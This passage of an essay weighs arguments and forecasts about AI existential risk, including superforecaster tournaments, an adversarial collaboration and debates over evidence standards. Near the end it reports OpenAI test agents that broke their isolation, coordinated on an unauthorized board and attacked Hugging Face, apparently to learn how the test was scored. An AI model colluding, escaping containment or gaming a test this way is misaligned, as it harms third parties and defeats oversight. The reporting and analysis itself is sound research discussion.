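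Many ethics researchers don't weigh harms by expected value, and their objection holds even if the arithmetic is right. If a faulty algorithm cuts off someone's benefits, that person has a right to redress, however large the expected stakes are elsewhere. Loi and colleagues reach step 4 on longtermist method, but they give no reasons to think that advanced systems would have the right goals or would let people correct them. They also write that genuine dialogue is impossible until longtermists give up their method of assessing risk, which would require them to concede a main point before the dialogue starts.

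### Harms that add up

Loi and colleagues suggest another route to disaster, in which violations of human rights erode democracy and weakened democracies fail to cooperate, leaving countries unable to deal with existential threats. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár's co-author, develops a similar idea in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative". A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one grows out of smaller harms that weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

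A government's software could wrongly accuse thousands of people of fraud, causing many of them to stop trusting the state. Fake videos could then make the losers of an election doubt the result. If banks, hospitals and power companies had meanwhile come to rely on the same AI model, a cyberattack could disable it, and officials whom half the country no longer believed would have to organize the recovery. All of this could happen without any AI system that seeks power or is smarter than a person.

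Advocates who accept this account have to concede that perfect alignment would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. They would also have to treat work on accountability and recourse as protection against catastrophe, and fund it accordingly. Carlsmith's six premises describe a different path, so an estimate built on them leaves this one out. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" primarily for extinction, which would also leave out a collapse that people survive.

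If ethics researchers accepted that present harms matter because they can lead to collapse, they would have to concede that existential catastrophe is reasonable to plan for and that forecasts have a place in the planning. They might find it harder to accept that this argument gives no reason to address a biased loan program that ruins a thousand families but threatens no institution. Many of them would say that the program deserves attention anyway because of the harm to those families, and they would be right to keep that reason separate.

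The accumulative account also has the weakness that critics see in P(doom). Loi and colleagues suspect that advocates overlook long causal chains because they are hard to model. Long chains are also improbable, because the probabilities of their links multiply to a small number, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. Many separate chains would raise the total probability, however. Five independent chains with a 6 percent chance each would give a total of roughly 27 percent, but these numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on the links. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that the question needs empirical research.

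Researchers can work on parts of the problem without settling any of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers worry about groups of AI agents that are safe individually but dangerous together, while ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components will all fail in the same way. The banks, hospitals and power companies in the story above have this problem. Only six papers in their collection address it in a way that connects the two fields.

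## What happened when concerned experts and skeptical forecasters argued under rules

In the written exchanges, each side chose which arguments to answer, and nobody measured whether the answers changed anyone's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has twice brought people worried about AI together with skeptical forecasters, given them rules for arguing, and recorded their probability estimates.

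### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams on 59 questions and tried to persuade one another. The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they mostly paid for other things, including persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and good guesses about what other participants would predict.

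According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The gap was much wider for AI alone:

| AI causes, by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
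| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of debate barely narrowed this gap. The two groups made similar forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests by 2030, so near-term progress wasn't their main disagreement. When the organizers later asked superforecasters to assume AGI would exist by 2070, the forecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1 percent.

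Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of his colleagues, thought the format spread the debate over too many questions. The organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to do more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on. The tournament therefore showed that the two groups disagreed, but it was a weak test of whether careful argument could bring them together.

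### Why Alexander mostly kept his own number

When the institute published these results in 2023, Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether he had to lower his estimate.

He concluded that the disagreement was real. He did not think that bad incentives explained the low numbers, and he pointed out that both groups had forecast sensibly wherever they had past data, as with natural pandemics. He also considered whether ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released after the tournament, had made its results obsolete. Judging by how forecasters on Metaculus had moved, he thought the superforecasters might now accept a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, still far below his own estimate.

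Alexander gave two reasons for not deferring. He thought that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also answering a dozen other questions. He had also read McCluskey's account of what the skeptics said, and recognized "the same dumb arguments" he was used to dismissing. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, and joked that he was following the participants' example by going no further, since they had refused to defer to one another.

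This reaches step 5 of the scale of engagement, because Alexander said how far the skeptics had moved him. The quality of the people who disagreed moved him, but their arguments had the opposite effect. He knew those arguments mainly from McCluskey, who was on his side. McCluskey had reported that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, and that one found it a great mystery how a machine could understand causality. These were not the skeptics' best arguments. Alexander guessed at a better one, that AI might kill many people without killing everyone, but he didn't say whether it should lower his estimate.

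### Eight weeks, eleven on each side

When Alexander blamed the stalemate on unfamiliar arguments, the institute had already run a study relevant to his explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025.

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected each to put the risk above 10 percent. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement referred the concerned participants.

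Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. A moderator joined most of the calls. The callers had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The organizers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Before the project began, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no comparable reading list for the concerned group.

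All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, and 1 to correct a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

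The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear shift. The concerned participants became less worried, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the skeptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public reacted after GPT-4's release, and one of these three went from 60 to 30 percent. Of the other three, one gave no reason, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one had decided that AI was somewhat more likely to take over without destroying humanity.

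That last change matters because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly. It counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently rules billions of people would not count, though many advocates would call it an existential catastrophe. But the definition explains only a little of the gap. When asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 1 percent and the concerned group gave 32 percent.

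The participants replied to each other's arguments. Some skeptics argued that an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to wipe them out. Blake (all names are aliases) asked who would hunt down every cockroach on Earth, when most live nowhere near people. Concerned participants answered that an indifferent AI could still want the land, energy and materials that people use, and might remove people who could threaten it. Skeptics countered that violence is costly and risky, and that a clever system would have easier ways to get what it wanted. These replies are step 4 on both sides, and neither group's views changed much.

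### Whether each side could state the other's case

At the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared what each group said for itself with what the other group said for it. They concluded that both had summarized the other side well. Set next to each other, the lists match like this:

| Argument, as its own side gave it | In the other side's summary? |
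|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | |
| Extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| Little evidence shows that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | In passing |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly |
| 2100 is too soon | In part |
| **Concerned** | |
| Survival requires many things to go right | No |
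| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes, as a possibility |
| Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes |

A reader of the institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, perhaps partly because each person could name only three. The omission is important because that argument is the mirror image of the skeptics' own leading argument. Teshi, a concerned participant, said during the project that skeptics list the events that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the events that would have to happen for humanity to survive.

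An estimate of the risk can depend on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require a series of events. Suppose there are five independent events, each with an even chance of going well. If extinction requires all five to go badly, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If survival requires all five to go well, the probability of extinction is about 97 percent. Both groups told the organizers that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

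The skeptics had heard this argument. Wesley told Blake on one of the calls that "very few" of the ways things could go would leave humans alive. The skeptics may have taken this as a statement of the conclusion, while the concerned group considered it a reason.

The organizers' check was also easier than an ideological Turing test. Participants wrote their summaries under their own team's label, and the organizers judged the match without asking either group whether it recognized its views. In the same survey, three of the eleven concerned participants and one of the skeptics were dissatisfied with how well the other side understood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

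### What the failure to converge shows about ignorance

The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could list most of the other side's reasons, but their median estimate of the danger rose by 0.02 percentage points. It should have risen much more if they had doubted the danger mainly because they had never learned the argument. This is better evidence than Field's survey because it comes from following the same people as they learned. Field found that people unfamiliar with safety concepts worry less, but could not show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of worry came first.

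After spending time with the skeptics, the concerned group still had a median forecast more than 160 times theirs. Some critics suspect that advocates talk only to each other and would worry less if they spent time with thoughtful skeptics, but this result is evidence that such contact doesn't do much to reduce their concern.

The way the organizers chose participants limits what the study can show. The skeptics had already taken part in a 2022 tournament full of arguments about extinction and still put the risk below 1 percent. Anyone those arguments had persuaded would not have qualified for the 2023 study. It therefore followed the people least likely to be persuaded, and cannot show how an ordinary skeptical engineer or journalist would respond to 80 hours of reading. With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's forecast. The study had no control group, and neither team was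 meant to represent AI ethics researchers or people who hold the normal technology view.

Open Philanthropy's role in referring advocates deserves scrutiny because it had already made AI risk a funding priority. It may have picked people from its own circle who reason alike. But the skeptics would then also have heard from the advocates the foundation considered best able to explain the case. Those advocates failed to persuade them, which a funder hoping to vindicate its priorities would not have wanted.

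Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields seldom abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data from a joint experiment, while participants in the AI debate had only each other's reasoning and two months of news to help them forecast events years or decades ahead.

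### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four. A useful crux needs an uncertain answer that would also change someone's estimate of catastrophe. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the two estimates she would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

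P(doom) = P(yes) × P(doom | yes) + P(no) × P(doom | no)

The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced systems could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Yael, a concerned participant, put the chance of this at 31.5 percent. She would then raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30.5 percent, and otherwise lower it to 19.4 percent. The average is

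0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

which is what she already believed. She could not expect the answer to change her mind in one direction on average. Two people can still expect to end up closer together if they disagree about how likely the answer is. Blake, whose estimate was 0.2 percent, thought a yes only 15 percent likely and would hardly move either way. The gap between him and Yael would grow from 22.7 points to 30.3 after a yes, and shrink to 19.2 after a no. Weighted by a compromise probability of 22 percent for a yes, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or one point less than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5 percent.

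Resolving the best crux they found would therefore widen the gap between these two, in percentage points, if the event that worried Yael happened, and narrow it if it did not.

The table shows how likely the median participant in each group thought certain events were by 2030, and how high they would put the risk if those events happened. The median risk estimates started at 0.10 percent for the skeptics and 25 percent for the concerned experts.

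| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities above | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 30% |
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
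| An agreed theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |

Skeptics said they would take a real demonstration seriously, but it would raise their estimate tenfold to only 1 percent. The concerned group was equally cautious. If evaluators found no such abilities by 2030, its median estimate would fall only from 25 percent to about 23.

Each group trusted its own kind of expert. The median skeptic gave no weight to alignment researchers changing their minds. One skeptic, Gus, said these researchers think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should change his view just because they changed theirs, and it would depend on their reasons. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than to alignment researchers doing so.

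Several common topics of public debate, including near-term economic growth and whether governments require tests of AI before its release, made no difference to the median participant on either side. Participants disagreed about what economic growth of more than 15 percent in a single year would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people could control AI well enough to profit from it. Four thought it would make no difference.

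### Similar fears on different schedules

The two groups agreed much more when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
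| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Skeptics put the probability at 90 percent and concerned participants at 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said never. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, machines would struggle with physical work for a long time, and societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

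These skeptics did not consider AI harmless. Gus wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Skeptics like these disagree with the advocates' estimates more than with their priorities.

But the thousand-year figures should not carry much weight. Most good evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023. Two groups that know nothing about a distant century may give similar numbers for different reasons. It also matters for policy today whether the danger arrives within one lifetime or is spread over a thousand years.

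### An hour with an advocate at Harvard

A smaller study suggests that people who are new to the subject respond differently. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections he had collected in advance. Questions from the audience followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared surveys that 89 people filled in before and after the event.

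They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range of 40 to 60 percent to the range of 60 to 80 percent. Not everyone moved:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
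| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, such as the point that language models may understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. They acknowledge that the evidence for this, two people out of ten, is weak.

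Advocates could say the newcomers' response supports their complaint, since people who had barely heard the argument found it convincing once someone explained it. But the newcomers had arrived about as worried as everyone else, which does not fit the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people calm. After the event, those who knew the least were the most worried. A critic could reply that an hour with one eloquent speaker persuades people who haven't heard the other side but not those who have.

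The design cannot separate these readings. The two authors were the event's speaker and moderator, and one had written the book. People who chose to attend a talk under this title were already unusually alarmed compared with AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, and nobody tested whether an hour with Narayanan or a superforecaster would lower a similar audience's estimates just as easily.

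The adversarial collaboration and the Harvard event together suggest that ignorance of the argument explains some people's opinions but not others'. Hearing the argument shifts newcomers' opinions, at least for an evening, but further exposure does little to change the views of people who already know it well.

### The forecasts after 2022

Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up that also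 found both groups had underestimated progress. Alexander had noticed an early sign of this in 2023. Superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, but a leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

The experts' Olympiad forecasts were more accurate, which favors the concerned side on the speed of progress. That result is weaker evidence about extinction, because superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 had still put that risk at only 1 percent, and the skeptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century. Faster progress does weaken the skeptics' more specific claim that AI will need until 2450 to displace people, because that date depends on long delays between a capable system and a dominant one.

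The institute has since surveyed a larger panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation. The people and the question differ from those in 2022, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts. In another 2026 publication, the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

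The panel answered in April and May, before the kind of event that skeptics had said would interest them. According to OpenAI's technical report, a swarm of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

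One of the 2023 cruxes fits this fairly well. It asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it displayed power-seeking behavior, such as autonomous hacking. The median skeptic put the chance at 5 percent and the median concerned participant at 30 percent. The attack meets the description of the behavior, but it is debatable whether OpenAI tried to disable the system, since it moved to contain the agents and later paused some training. If that counts, the concerned group made the better forecast. Yet the median skeptic had promised to respond with an estimate of just 0.20 percent, so a skeptic could keep that promise and still seem, to an advocate, to have ignored the event.

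A coordinated break-in is not enough to meet the stronger crux, which concerns self-copying, acquiring resources and surviving a shutdown. James, a skeptic, had explained in advance why even meeting that crux might not alarm him. Evaluators might find only weak forms of these abilities, the AI would not need to have harmed anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to tighten their defenses. Some of the concerned participants agreed that such a finding could be reassuring, because it would show that testing worked. A skeptic can therefore see the attack as an accident that people discovered within days, while an advocate can point to the hundreds of agents that cooperated even though their developers had tried to keep them apart.

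It is not known whether the eleven skeptics have raised their estimates since July. Among critics who have published a response, Narayanan and Kapoor became less confident that controlling AI will be easy but kept their overall view. The closest thing to a precedent is from May 2023. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters that month, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers.

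The participants' predictions about how their estimates would change are also an uncertain guide to what they will do. The concerned group did not expect new AI policies to change its estimates much, yet three of its members lowered theirs during the project because governments had begun to pay attention. The group's forecasts also changed when its members had more time to think. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant thought that two deadly AI incidents, the second worse than the first, would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour's thought, the figure was 17 percent, which meant the incidents would lower the risk, perhaps by frightening governments into acting.

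## Whether each side applies its standards to itself

In the 2023 study, skeptics were more willing to learn from superforecasters, while concerned participants were more willing to learn from alignment researchers. Either preference could be sensible, or it could be favoritism. The symmetry test helps distinguish the two by checking whether a person would still accept a standard if it counted against her own conclusion.

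Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) describes how Galef, who writes about reasoning, tried her "selective skeptic test" on herself. She came across a study that concluded people succeed more with a "soldier mindset", her term for defending beliefs instead of testing them. She searched its methods for flaws and found plenty. Then, "somewhat grudgingly," she applied the test by imagining that the same study had reached the opposite conclusion.

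In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander, now one of the best-known advocates, described the failure that such a test should catch. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. The thief tells ranchers that nobody can own a cow because nothing stays the same thing over time, but he expects the bank to recognize him when he comes back for his money. Another character, a science official, finds a good reason to reject each new study that favors a minimum wage, including a worldwide experiment. He then accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that minimum wages do harm.

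A person can apply the same standard to two claims and accept only one of them. Someone who believes a friend's report of rain but wants proof of an alien landing is doing this, because the landing was far less likely to begin with. Better evidence or higher stakes can also justify treating claims differently. Any such reason has to be one the other side could use too. An ethics researcher may check company-funded studies twice if she also double-checks studies paid for by foundations she likes. She can't justify the extra check by saying that safety researchers are wrong, since they could say the same about her.

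A person can also pass the test of consistency and be wrong about everything. Alexander's story ends with a gunfight in which the philosopher Protagoras boasts that he alone was consistent, because he had always said that his own interest determined the truth.

### Why unwelcome evidence gets a harder look

Most people apply standards unevenly without meaning to. The philosopher Thomas Kelly begins *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Each had read the studies that challenged its view more carefully than the others and found flaws in them, most of which were real.

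Kelly argues that a real flaw in an argument counts in full, whatever made someone look for it. If Cebes rejects Socrates's argument that the soul is immortal just because he dislikes the conclusion, he has no good reason to reject it. But if his disbelief makes him search until he finds a word that changes meaning halfway through, the argument fails, just as it would if a believer had found the problem. An advocate who finds an error in a skeptic's paper can therefore ignore the complaint that she would never have checked a friendly paper so closely.

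People also look harder for other explanations of facts they dislike. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor, a supporter tends to stop there, while an opponent looks for another cause and may find a good one. Reactions to the Hugging Face attack followed this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for an explanation other than misalignment and found that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. When a model behaves well in a test, it is advocates who ask whether the model recognized the test, while critics tend to accept the result. Both alternative explanations deserve attention, but each side ends up with more of them for the evidence it dislikes.

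Kelly wonders whether selective scrutiny might be the "Original Sin of Cognition", but he does not simply condemn it, since scientists also spend more effort on results that contradict their theories than on results that fit. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. But Kelly separates how long to examine an argument, which is a practical question, from how confident to be afterwards, which depends on the evidence. He thinks people who know about the habit should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, because years of uneven scrutiny have probably skewed their evidence. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky and Hanson should both be somewhat less confident, because each has been defending his position since at least 2008.

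### "Read the literature first"

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected the complaints that the safety and ethics camps make about each other and warned that the two camps are partly stereotypes. The safety camp objects that ethics researchers dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models could become. Ethics researchers complain that the safety camp "disregards their expertise in the relevant areas."

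Neither side consistently applies its standards to itself. Alexander judged the skeptics in the 2022 tournament largely by a summary from someone who shared his worries. Field's survey, which advocates could cite against skeptics, never tested advocates on their critics' work. Loi and colleagues write that advocates in general believe superintelligence is inevitable, but Carlsmith doesn't believe this.

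Nobody reads the other side before dismissing it on every subject, because that would mean reading astrologers too. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends some refusals to read. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) points out that ordinary people know many things outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes around the sun. If a specialist gives them a clever argument to the contrary, they can reasonably reply that it would look convincing to them whether or not it was sound. An engineer who has never read Carlsmith could use this defense, and so could an advocate who has never read a paper on fairness. But it works only if they know that the conclusion is false, which is much harder to establish about AI than about the earth's orbit.

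A better rule is that the more someone claims about the other side's arguments, the more of them they need to read. Someone who says "I have other work to do" needs to read very little. Someone who says that the argument from instrumental convergence fails needs to read its best defenses, as Thorstad did, and someone who says that the other side has no arguments needs to read the most.

### "Extraordinary claims need strong evidence"

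Narayanan and Kapoor press this standard hardest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay written before their work on normal technology. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, "You would ask to see our evidence." A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a theory of what causes the event. Astronomers can use both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, so the probabilities are only judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't act on them, because a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits, such as those who would lose access to open models.

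Others have made the same complaint more bluntly. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes many predictions that AGI will arrive soon for a "thorough lack of any evidence." Salvaggio calls the evidence for a path to AGI "flimsy." Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe. But he thinks expert judgment may be the best evidence available, and he recommends ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

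Advocates make the same demand of their critics. According to Bristow and colleagues, they accuse the ethics camp of dismissing uncontrollable AI "without having sound arguments for doing so." The 2023 study found that the two sides disagree about which claim is extraordinary, so the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can't settle the dispute. The answer depends on what one compares AI with. No technology has wiped out humanity, but more capable species have often displaced less capable ones.

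Narayanan and Kapoor don't fully meet their own standard. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions on AI are "likely to increase x-risk", as they also claim. They could answer that a person can know that removing a lock makes burglary more likely without knowing the burglary rate. That is a fair answer, but an advocate can also use it to argue that a race between AI companies raises the danger, without putting a number on it. The Forum post has a similar problem. Its author has argued that AI risk is not important and uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policy, but nobody has run a trial showing that the risk is unimportant.

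The most confident advocates do worse at applying their standards to themselves. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and that Soares puts them above 95 percent and objects even to calling this a "risk". Near certainty about an event without precedent needs much stronger support than Carlsmith's 10 percent, and LeCun's estimate of effectively zero needs equally strong support.

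Both sides could accept a different rule for the burden of proof. Whoever burdens or endangers other people would have to justify it, and the greater the burden or danger, the stronger the justification would have to be. Narayanan and Kapoor already apply this rule to governments that would restrict open models, and a safety advocate can apply it to a company that exposes everyone to a system it can't reliably control. People who propose incident reports would need little justification. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a great deal, because they want to stop all work toward superintelligence, if necessary by bombing data centers. So would companies that want to build superintelligence while admitting that they don't know how to align it.

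### "Look at their funding or psychology"

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates of the danger might be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who agree. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the safety community as insular, and suggest that a high P(doom) has become a way to "signal one's identity and commitment to the cause." They add that forecasting attracts effective altruists, who tend to worry about extinction. Ethics researchers point to conflicts of interest among the safety movement's political advisers. Bristow and colleagues report that some on the safety side have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as mere arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues".

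Either side's views can be attributed to who joins it or what they gain from it. People who find AI terrifying may refuse to work on it, which would leave the field with calmer researchers. Someone who doubts the hype is more likely than others to start a newsletter about it, and then has subscribers who expect more doubt. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject stories of doom while running an AI company, and a co-author of Swoboda and colleagues' paper on skeptics' objections works for the Future of Life Institute. These influences are reasons to check their work, but they don't show whether it is right.

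Motive matters most when the audience depends on someone to select the facts. Kelly imagines a friend who passes on every bad story about a man named Leopold and leaves out the good ones. Each story may be true, but the listener still gets a false picture. A P(doom) given without its reasoning is similar, because the audience has to trust a judgment it can't inspect. Motive matters less when an argument is set out in full, because the audience can check it. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to refute the claim that people lack free will, and Kelly points out that any real flaw he found would count just as much as one found by someone who hoped the claim was true.

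Salvaggio comes closer than most to applying the standard to himself. He compares a conference on AGI to a church service for someone else's faith, but he doesn't think the participants are frauds. He also says his view comes partly from making art out of AI's glitches. An artist who looks for failures will see more of them than most users do, and knowing his background lets readers allow for that. The headline about doomers "selling a worldview" is less even-handed because it applies that charge only to the advocates, although the article also describes the normal technology view as a worldview.

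### "Look at their forecasting record"

Critics who trust superforecasters on extinction cite their track records, while advocates cite forecasts about AI that the same people got wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reject track records as a standard for existential risk. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. Using the logarithmic score, which severely penalizes confident mistakes, they calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

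Their figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions, still far more than anyone will ever answer. Their conclusion holds, and it counts against the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as much as against an advocate's 10 percent, so they treat both sides alike on this standard.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor show about rare events, because people can build a track record of predicting how quickly AI improves even though nobody can build one for extinction.

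A critic who cites the superforecasters' records should mention how badly they misjudged AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad. Advocates who bring up that error should add that the tournament's experts also underestimated the progress, and that the *AI 2027* team has since moved its own predicted dates later.

### "Long chains of argument are unreliable"

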